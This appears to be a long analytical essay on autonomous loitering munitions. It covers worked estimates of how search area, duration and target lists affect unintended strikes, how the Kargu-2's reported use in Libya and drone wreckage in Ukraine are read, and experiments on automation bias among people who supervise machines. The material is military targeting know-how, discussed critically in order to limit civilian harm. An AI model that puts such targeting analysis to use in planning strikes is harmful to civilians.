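A calculation with invented figures shows how much a commander can achieve by setting limits. Suppose a radar-seeking munition searches 400 square kilometres for four hours. Every 1,000 square kilometres contain, on average, one radar that matches the stored list but that the commander does not want to hit. Each of these radars comes on briefly, once every eight hours on average.

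expected unintended matches = radars per km² × area × switch-ons per hour × hours

0.001 × 400 × 0.125 × 4 = 0.2

A commander who launches 50 such missions should expect about ten unintended matches. Halving either the area or the time reduces the expected number per mission from 0.2 to 0.1, and halving both reduces it to 0.05.

The time limit helps only because these radars are usually off. If they all ran continuously, the area would contain 0.4 of them on average, and the munition would encounter them on its first sweep. Only a smaller area or a shorter target list would then reduce the number it encounters.

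A munition can dive only once, so the first match decides what it hits. Suppose that the area also contains enemy radars, which should produce 0.8 matches in four hours. Let u be the expected number of unintended matches and i the expected number of intended ones. If radars come on at random, the chance of hitting the wrong one is the share of matches that are unintended, multiplied by the chance of any match at all:

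u / (u + i) × (1 − e^−(u + i))

The table compares the original plan with two stricter ones, with percentages rounded.

| Plan | u | i | Hits a wrong radar | Hits an enemy radar | Hits nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 km² for 4 hours | 0.2 | 0.8 | 13% | 51% | 37% |
| 400 km² for 2 hours | 0.1 | 0.4 | 8% | 31% | 61% |
| 200 km² around the enemy radars for 4 hours | 0.1 | 0.8 | 7% | 53% | 41% |

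Both limits cut the risk by roughly the same amount, but the shorter search also makes the weapon much less useful. The smaller area does not make it less useful if the commander knows which half contains the enemy radars. Good intelligence before launch is therefore part of controlling the weapon.

Shortening the target list has a similar effect. If three quarters of the unwanted radars are of one type, deleting that type from the list reduces the expected number of unintended matches from 0.2 to 0.05, but the munition will then ignore enemy radars of that type too.

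All these results depend on the estimated density of radars, which may be wrong. Radars cluster around ports and airfields, so a regional average can be far too low for a search area that includes one. A war also changes how often people switch radars on.

The same reasoning applies to a drone that searches for vehicles with a trained image model. Suppose it passes over 200 civilian vehicles and mistakes 1 per cent of them for military ones. It would make two false matches on average, or one if it searched half the area. But distribution shift might raise the error rate to 5 per cent, which would mean ten false matches among the same 200 vehicles. The commander therefore has to estimate how often the software will be wrong, as well as what is in the area, which the radar-seeking munition also requires.

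### Limits as control before launch

A commander can control the weapon before launch by setting an area, a time limit and a target list. This control doesn't require a radio link or a decision within seconds. Bode and Watts recommend limits on area and duration for all loitering munitions. The ICRC also wants limits on target types, and would allow autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.

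The main weakness of such limits is that they cannot adjust to anything that happens later. If a family shelters next to a radar an hour after launch, Harpy's settings stay the same. A radio link would help, and according to Bode and Watts, IAI developed one for Harpy in the early 2000s. But Harpy has no camera, so an operator would still need a way to learn about the family.

A boundary also depends on navigation. Many loitering munitions find their position by satellite, and enemies can jam or fake the signals. A munition that miscalculates its position would apply its boundary in the wrong place, much as the Patriot battery at Dhahran searched the wrong part of the sky. A time limit is harder to defeat, because the munition eventually runs out of fuel or battery power. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* contrasts this limited flight time with mines,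 which can stay in place for very long periods, but notes that some loitering munitions can land inert and fly again after refuelling.

Manufacturers are also extending the range of loitering munitions. The American companies Kratos and AeroVironment have launched a small Switchblade munition from a drone in flight, which Kratos said extends the munition's useful range "by orders of magnitude". Even modest increases matter, because the area a munition can reach grows with the square of its range. The Polish Warmate has a range of 30 kilometres and the Turkish Kargu-2 has a range of 10, so the Warmate can reach nine times the area.

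### The Bode and Watts catalogue

Bode and Watts catalogued 24 loitering munitions from companies in ten countries, including eight Israeli and four American models. They chose market leaders, newer manufacturers, weapons that had been used in combat and a few that never entered service. They left out Iranian designs such as the Shahed-136, partly for lack of data and partly because these may not be loitering munitions. The catalogue lists three mainly for use against radars, nine against armoured vehicles and 12 against soldiers and light vehicles, although the headings of the printed table give eight and 13 for the last two groups.

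The study is qualitative. Bode and Watts did not code the weapons, which would have meant sorting their features into fixed categories for statistical comparison. They wrote a description of each one from public material, preferring what manufacturers and defence ministries had published themselves. They do give some counts:

| Feature | Number out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Some automated navigation | 24 |
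| Can carry a fragmentation warhead, for use against people | 14 |
| Target-recognition software, as advertised or described | At least 8 |
| Any reference to AI technologies | 2 |

Only two munitions, the Kargu-2 and the Russian Lancet-3, have references to AI, and of these only the Kargu-2 is among the eight with target recognition. The other seven may recognise targets with hand-written software, or they may use trained models that their makers have not mentioned. Public material does not show which is the case, but many proposed rules depend on the answer.

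Most of the manufacturers advertise that a person approves each strike, and most of the munitions reportedly let the operator call off a strike. But Bode and Watts conclude that the weapons appear to have a "latent capability" to select and strike targets without further intervention. They argue that sensor-based targeting, over ever larger areas and longer periods, has made it harder to predict where, when and against whom a weapon will use force. Human control over specific targeting decisions may therefore be "more nominal than meaningful".

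The catalogue is good evidence of what manufacturers sell and how designs have changed since the 1980s. It is weaker evidence of how soldiers use the weapons, as Bode and Watts acknowledge, because armed forces rarely publish their rules of engagement. The sample is not random, so eight out of 24 does not mean that a third of all loitering munitions have target recognition.

Brochures are an unreliable source on autonomy because companies may exaggerate it to customers and play it down to the United Nations. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, whom Bode and Watts quote, notes that the advertised autonomy often consists of flight corrections on the way to a target that a person has identified.

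Supporters of loitering munitions argue that a weapon that can wait and look gives its user more chance to spare civilians than a mortar or rocket does. Bode and Watts reply that the user of a mortar has a better idea of where the shell will land. Their reply is persuasive for the Harpy but much less so for the Harop, whose operator sees the target before attacking.

Bode and Watts also want states to ban machine learning in the targeting functions of loitering munitions, because it could make strikes harder to predict and explain. They found no reference to AI for Harpy, so this ban would probably not affect it, but their proposed limits on area and duration would.

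### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a 7-kilogramme quadcopter from the Turkish company STM that can fly for 30 minutes. It became famous because of one paragraph in a report of more than 500 pages on breaches of the Libyan arms embargo (UN Panel of Experts on Libya, 2021). The panel wrote that during a 2020 offensive by the Turkish-backed Government of National Accord against forces loyal to Khalifa Haftar, drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops. It added that these systems could attack without a data connection to an operator, and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

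The panel's paragraph supports a weaker claim than the one news outlets around the world reported, that a drone might have attacked people on its own for the first time. The word "or" leaves open which weapons carried out which attacks. The panel wrote that the munitions had been programmed to work without a link, but not that the link was off during any particular strike. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the report does not say for certain that such systems killed anyone.

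The panel used the phrase "significant casualties" to refer to Haftar's forces' Pantsir S-1 air-defence systems, but The Verge took it to mean his forces in general. For this part of the report, the panel drew on confidential military sources, UN reporting, published analyses and social media commentary, so outsiders cannot check which source supports the claim about programming.

Experts read the paragraph differently. Kallenborn told The Verge that it "heavily implies" the use of machine learning in the attack. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, thought that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously but that nobody necessarily knew whether it had been. He also noted that the same fighting involved howitzers and long-range missiles, which makes it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

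Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reported that STM rejected the account. Its chief executive said that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pushed the button. This is hard to reconcile with STM's advertising in 2018, which promoted the Kargu-2 as having "both autonomous and manual modes". STM has also claimed that the drone's onboard machine-learning software lets it respond to vehicles and people. After the UN report, STM dropped the word "autonomous" from its description of the weapon and stressed human approval. Bode and Watts think STM most likely changed only its language.

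The 2018 advertising does not prove the panel right either, because it mentioned firing and forgetting "through entry of the target coordinates", and a munition that flies to entered coordinates does not select a target. The evidence shows that Kargu-2s reached Libya and that the panel believed they could find targets alone, but it is unknown whether one ever did so there.

The panel also lists Harpy among the weapons transferred to the same side. Nobody disputes that Harpy normally selects its own targets. Journalists focused on the drone with the trained model, although the evidence that it could select targets was much weaker.

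### Trained guidance in the war in Ukraine

When Bode and Watts finished their catalogue in April 2023, their evidence for AI in loitering munitions came from advertising and press reports. The war in Ukraine has since produced physical evidence. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin module, a small computer that can run neural networks, in the drone's wreckage. It held unencrypted object-recognition software, so the investigators could read the code.

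The find confirms that the drone carried recognition software, but does not by itself support the headline's claim that the drone chose its target. The same module could have been tracking a target that an operator had selected on video seconds earlier. To distinguish these two cases, investigators would need a record of the drone's mode or the operator's commands. If the code is readable, it may show which kinds of object the software was meant to find.

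*Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russia's long-range autonomous weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, states as fact that Russia uses drones and missiles that can lock on to targets automatically and continue after losing contact with the operator. It also reports a claim by Ukrainian intelligence that some drones and cruise missiles can search for and choose targets. Ukrainian intelligence is well placed to examine wreckage, but it belongs to one side in the war, so the second claim needs more support than the first.

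Part of this technology was already in use in the 1980s, when American Tomahawk missiles navigated by comparing camera images of the ground with stored ones, as Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN note. A trained model can also recognise a type of vehicle in a place that nobody photographed beforehand.

Ukraine uses such software too. In *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it. Now without an operator"), a Radio Svoboda report on Ukrainian forces, Martyshchenko quotes an enthusiastic speaker who says the AI detects a target from a kilometre away and marks it with a box, even if the person cannot see it. The formal procedure is the same as with the Harop, but an operator who approves a target they cannot see is relying on the model rather than checking the target independently.

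Jamming gives both armies a strong reason to make their drones more autonomous. A drone that needs its operator until impact fails when the link is lost, while one with terminal guidance can finish the attack. Maksym Savanevskyi's October 2026 article in LB.ua, *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* ("The development can no longer be stopped"), discusses why jamming may be losing its effect and what decoys can do instead.

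### What outsiders can establish

The public record on these weapons combines advertising, official findings and physical evidence, which do not all support the same conclusions.

| Munition | What its maker advertises | What officials or wreckage confirm | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | It attacks radars autonomously | The UN Panel of Experts on Libya lists a transfer | Whether anyone has used the autonomous mode in combat |
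| Kargu-2 | Autonomous and manual modes in 2018, human approval of every strike since 2021 | The panel lists a transfer | Whether it attacked anyone in Libya without an operator |
| Warmate | Human approval, and for one version a "fully autonomous attack mode" on selected targets | The panel lists a transfer, and the maker recognised its fuselage in a photograph | Who operated it in Libya, and how |
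| Russian drone that Katola describes | No advertising on record | Investigators found recognition software in the wreckage | Whether an operator chose the target |

In every row, the main unknown is how people used the weapon. Kallenborn explains that a Kargu-2 "used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". Both dive at the same kind of target and leave the same debris. Engineers can also move recognition software from one drone to another, so observers can learn little from the model of drone. AeroVironment officials said in early 2023 that the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today".

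This makes it very hard for outsiders to verify a rule that a person must approve every strike. Limits on area, time and target type are somewhat easier to check, because investigators can map where munitions landed, compare flight times with launch reports and see what was hit. A strike on a bus 50 kilometres outside the declared search area clearly breaks a limit, whichever kind of software the munition used. A strike inside the area proves less, because the munition could have landed there by luck.

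Better proof would have to come from the armed force that launched the weapon. A loitering munition destroys itself and often its records, so the useful logs are those at the control station. For a Harop or a Kargu-2 with a working link, these could include the video and the operator's commands. For a Harpy without a link, they would contain only the area, time limit and frequencies the crew entered before launch.

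## What experiments show about people supervising automation

Requiring a person to approve every strike protects bystanders only if that person notices when the machine is wrong. Accident reports and wreckage give little idea of how often operators notice, because nobody counts the wrong labels that crews reject. Experimenters plant the errors themselves, so they can count both the ones people catch and the ones they miss.

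Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the machine raised no alarm. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) applies both terms to AI, but one of its examples did not involve AI. The UK Post Office relied on faulty accounting software, and 736 people who ran its branches were wrongfully prosecuted despite substantial evidence of errors in the system.

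### Experiments without machine learning

*Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a moving circle centred, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on the map, and responded when a gauge went into the red. Half also had a monitoring aid that announced these events and gave instructions. The aid used no machine learning, since the experimenters had planned its failures in advance. The students knew that the aid sometimes failed and that the map and gauges were always right.

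The aid stayed silent during six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed 2.44 of these six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. The difference is about 1.5 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. In another six events, the aid gave an instruction that the map or gauges contradicted. The students followed 3.92 of these six wrong instructions on average, and almost a quarter followed all six.

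Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. They underestimated the aid, guessing that its instructions were right 82 per cent of the time when the true figure was 94 per cent. They may have followed it despite their doubts because checking it took effort. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the tasks tended to make more errors of both kinds.

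Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, studied a task much closer to weapons control. The US Navy was designing a Tomahawk cruise missile that operators could redirect in flight, and someone would have to choose which missile to send to a new target. Sixty-four students made this choice twice, using a printed table of missiles and targets. In one trial, the table also used symbols to rank three candidate missiles. A fixed algorithm produced the ranking from the time to impact, the priorities of missiles and targets, and how long each missile could still loiter. For half the students, the algorithm's top choice was wrong because the algorithm could not account for a piece of intelligence.

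The symbols made the students much faster (partial eta squared 0.374, where researchers usually call anything above 0.14 large) but did not significantly affect overall accuracy. However, students who received a wrong recommendation chose the wrong missile more often than those who received a correct one (p = 0.024). Cummings and Guerlain give no effect size for this difference and warn that their test does not establish cause and effect. The students with the wrong recommendation also had an extra piece of intelligence to consider, which may itself have made their problem harder.

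Like the four air-defence rules in the case of the friendly jet, the algorithm failed because it lacked a fact that a person could have known. Cummings and Guerlain decided that their next prototype would list the usable missiles without recommending one. They also cite an experiment on icing in which pilots with a decision aid did better than unaided pilots when its advice was right but, despite their expertise, worse when it was wrong.

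### Does it matter what people call the machine?

These studies show that automation bias can occur without machine learning. They do not show whether people would supervise the same aid differently if they believed it was AI. No experiment seems to have varied only whether an aid was described as rule-based or as AI, and then counted the errors people caught.

The closest experiments varied what a system was called but did not measure whether people caught its errors. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) asked 397 people to rate a system given one of ten names, including "computer program", "automated system" and "artificial intelligence". Another 622 people read a short story in which a system or a human manager assigned or evaluated an employee's work. The name affected how complex people thought a system was and how much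 they trusted it. But trust does not reliably predict behaviour. Skitka's students followed an aid even though they had underrated it.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) measured behaviour, but they compared AI with a human adviser. About 9,000 adults in nine countries looked at pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each one belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. Participants were told that the adviser either had undergone extensive testing and training or was still undergoing it.

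Whether the adviser was human or AI made no consistent difference. People switched most often for the well-tested human, but they switched more often for the less-tested AI than for the less-tested human. Their background in AI mattered somewhat more. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. This is plausible, but the experimenters could not assign people a background in AI, and few respondents scored near the top of the scale.

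Some participants who switched were correcting a mistake, because the advice was right about half the time. They also had good reason to listen to an adviser if they could not tell the aircraft apart, and the average participant had identified only 53 per cent correctly during practice, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

### The West Point experiment

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) repeated the aircraft task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. It compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The paper calls the result the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. There seems to be no later experiment with serving operators.

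The analysis covers the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer from the picture. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds and civilians in 9.0 per cent. These figures seem to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it in an estimated 8.3 per cent of rounds and civilians in 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice score and attitudes to AI. By either measure, cadets made this error about half as often as civilians.

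Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which they interpret as "algorithm aversion", an unjustified distrust of machines. This figure is doubtful because, if the advice was right in only half of the rounds, people would have had to reject nearly all of the correct advice. The count probably includes many people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

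The cadets' advantage could come from military training, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, though they acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent correct in practice compared with 52 per cent for the civilians, and the statistical adjustment may not fully remove this difference. The civilians also took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and came from nine countries.

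Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the description said that the adviser had been extensively tested, though the civilians hardly reacted. If operators respond as the cadets did, an honest account of a weapon's test record, which Patriot crews lacked before 2003, could improve supervision whatever software the weapon runs on.

### Do visible rules help people catch mistakes?

The best evidence on this comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), which reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the sale prices of flats in New York with help from a model. Some saw how the model worked and others saw only its predictions. The models used either two or eight facts about each flat, but for almost all of the flats every participant received the same prediction.

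The simplest model estimated a flat's price by adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot to a fixed amount. Participants who could see these figures were much better at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary flats, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who were given a model that used eight facts and hid its workings. In all conditions, people would have done better on average by copying the model's predictions than by adjusting them.

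The experimenters then showed participants a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, far more than they were likely to be worth in such a flat. People who saw the model's workings could have spotted the mistake from the figure for bathrooms, but in three of the four experiments they corrected the model's price less than people who did not see the workings.

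The table gives the size of this disadvantage for the same flat in each experiment, calculated from the published test statistics. A value of 0.2 standard deviations is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

| Experiment | People compared | What was different | Disadvantage of seeing the workings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 998 | People first guessed the model's prediction | 0.19 |
| 2 | 598 | As in experiment 1, with prices scaled down | 0.34 |
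| 3 | 802 | People estimated all the prices before they saw the model | 0.01 |
| 4, no warning | 397 | People did not guess the model's prediction | 0.37 |
| 4, with warning | 403 | A message said that the flat was unusual | 0.00 |

The finding is therefore real but modest, and it depends on how people use the model. The first two experiments showed no significant difference in how far people moved from the model's price for another odd flat, which had one bedroom and two bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the strange layout. People who had just worked out the model's high price may also have stuck too close to it. Both explanations fit the third experiment, in which people had already looked at each flat and committed to a price.

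For air defence, this suggests that displaying all four conditions and their thresholds could make a crew less likely to question the label "missile". Asking the crew for their own judgement first might help, but they may not have time to give it. A warning about unusual inputs is quicker and suits both hand-written rules and trained models. But it would not save the friendly jet, because nothing on the screen would look unusual.

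The researchers designed the odd flats by examining the model's workings and noticing how much each bathroom added to the predicted price. An engineer with time to look for weaknesses can therefore benefit from the same information that distracts an operator.

The experiments varied whether participants could see a model's workings, but all the models were trained. A programmer could have written the same two-fact formula by hand, and participants could not have told the difference, so the result probably applies to hand-written formulas too. If-then rules might be easier to check than a sum of weighted numbers. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did not test such rules, and they note that rule lists or expert users could give different results.

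### Time pressure, workload and training

How people supervise machines may depend more on the situation than on the software. In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch to AI advice in the harder rounds. But those rounds varied both the time allowed and how much of the aircraft people could see, so the effect of time pressure alone is unknown. None of these experiments tested whether five seconds, the legal minimum that ARI proposes, is enough to review a machine's recommendation. The Tomahawk students worked faster when they had a recommendation, although nobody had told them to hurry, so operators might not use the time to think that a legal minimum would give them.

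Workload cannot fully explain the omission errors in the flight simulator, because the students without the aid did the same tasks and missed almost nothing. Workload may still have made the aid more tempting to rely on. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that workload, stress and time limits can make automation bias worse or better, but they leave these factors out of their analysis.

Skitka tested several remedies in another experiment with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Some received the usual training, some were told they had to verify every instruction from the aid, and some learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" next to each instruction.

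| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Usual training | 3.84 |
| Told that they must verify | 3.31 |
| Taught about the two kinds of error | 2.59 |

The lesson about errors significantly reduced commission errors, by about three quarters of a standard deviation compared with the usual training, but did not reduce omission errors. The word "Verify" and the second crew member had no detectable effect on either kind. A requirement that operators "must verify" each target may therefore achieve little unless they also learn how the machine typically goes wrong. Such a lesson is easier to prepare for a short list of rules than for a large neural network, because engineers can work out from the rules which aircraft the computer will mislabel.

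### How far the results apply to weapons

Most participants were students or members of the public, working with a screen or a sheet of paper. They received course credit or a few dollars, and their errors harmed no one. Low stakes may have made them careless, in which case the experiments exaggerate the problem. But combat adds fear and fatigue, which could make the problem worse.

The machines in these experiments also made far more mistakes than anyone would accept in a weapon. Skitka's aid failed in 12 of 100 events, and Horowitz and Kahn's adviser was wrong half the time. According to a review that Kahn and colleagues cite, people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A better classifier could therefore help less than its makers expect. For example, if a computer mislabels ten of every 1,000 friendly aircraft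 and the crew catches 60 per cent of these errors, four get through. If a new model halves the mislabels to five but the crew relaxes and catches only 20 per cent, four still get through.

Another limit of these experiments is that the machines only gave advice and people acted. Cummings and Guerlain use a ten-step scale of automation. At step 5 the computer acts if a person approves, and at step 6 it acts unless a person vetoes it in time. These steps roughly match Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes, but none of the experiments reached either step. When a weapon fires unless someone stops it, a crew that does nothing because it is distracted or unsure lets the machine's error through. Error rates from advice tasks may therefore underestimate the error rates with such weapons.

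The loss of the British Tornado resembles the laboratory results most closely, because a crew accepted a wrong label from a machine that was usually right. The loss of the F/A-18 resembles them less, because none of the experiments tested confusion about a machine's mode. Kahn and colleagues count the Vincennes shootdown as algorithm aversion, because the crew disregarded correct information from Aegis.

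The experiments also cast some doubt on larger crews as a remedy, because a second student did not catch errors the first one missed. But the second student had to solve 75 multiplication problems at the same time and had no special training. Officers in a ship's combat information centre have distinct roles and practise together, though on the Vincennes they passed mistakes on to one another.

### An experiment that would settle the question

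Researchers could ask serving air-defence operators to supervise a simulated weapon that shows everyone the same radar tracks, labels and errors. They would tell a randomly chosen half that engineers had written the weapon's rules and the other half that it was an AI trained on past tracks. Any consistent difference in the errors the two groups caught would come from the description.

A further comparison would have to vary how predictable the errors are. The four air-defence rules fail in the same way every time, so a crew could learn to suspect fast, diving jets that do not reply. The errors of a large neural network may follow no pattern that a crew can see. One group of operators should face errors with a pattern they could learn, and another group should face the same number of errors without such a pattern. In both groups, half of the operators should have to approve each engagement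 and half should only be able to veto it. Both halves should be tested with several time limits.

If operators in such an experiment missed 20 per cent of the wrong labels under one description and 10 per cent under the other, researchers would need about 200 independent wrong labels in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They could not get these by showing a few crews dozens of wrong labels each, because the crews would soon stop trusting the machine. An armed force could instead collect the data over several years by planting an occasional wrong label in its crews' existing simulator exercises.
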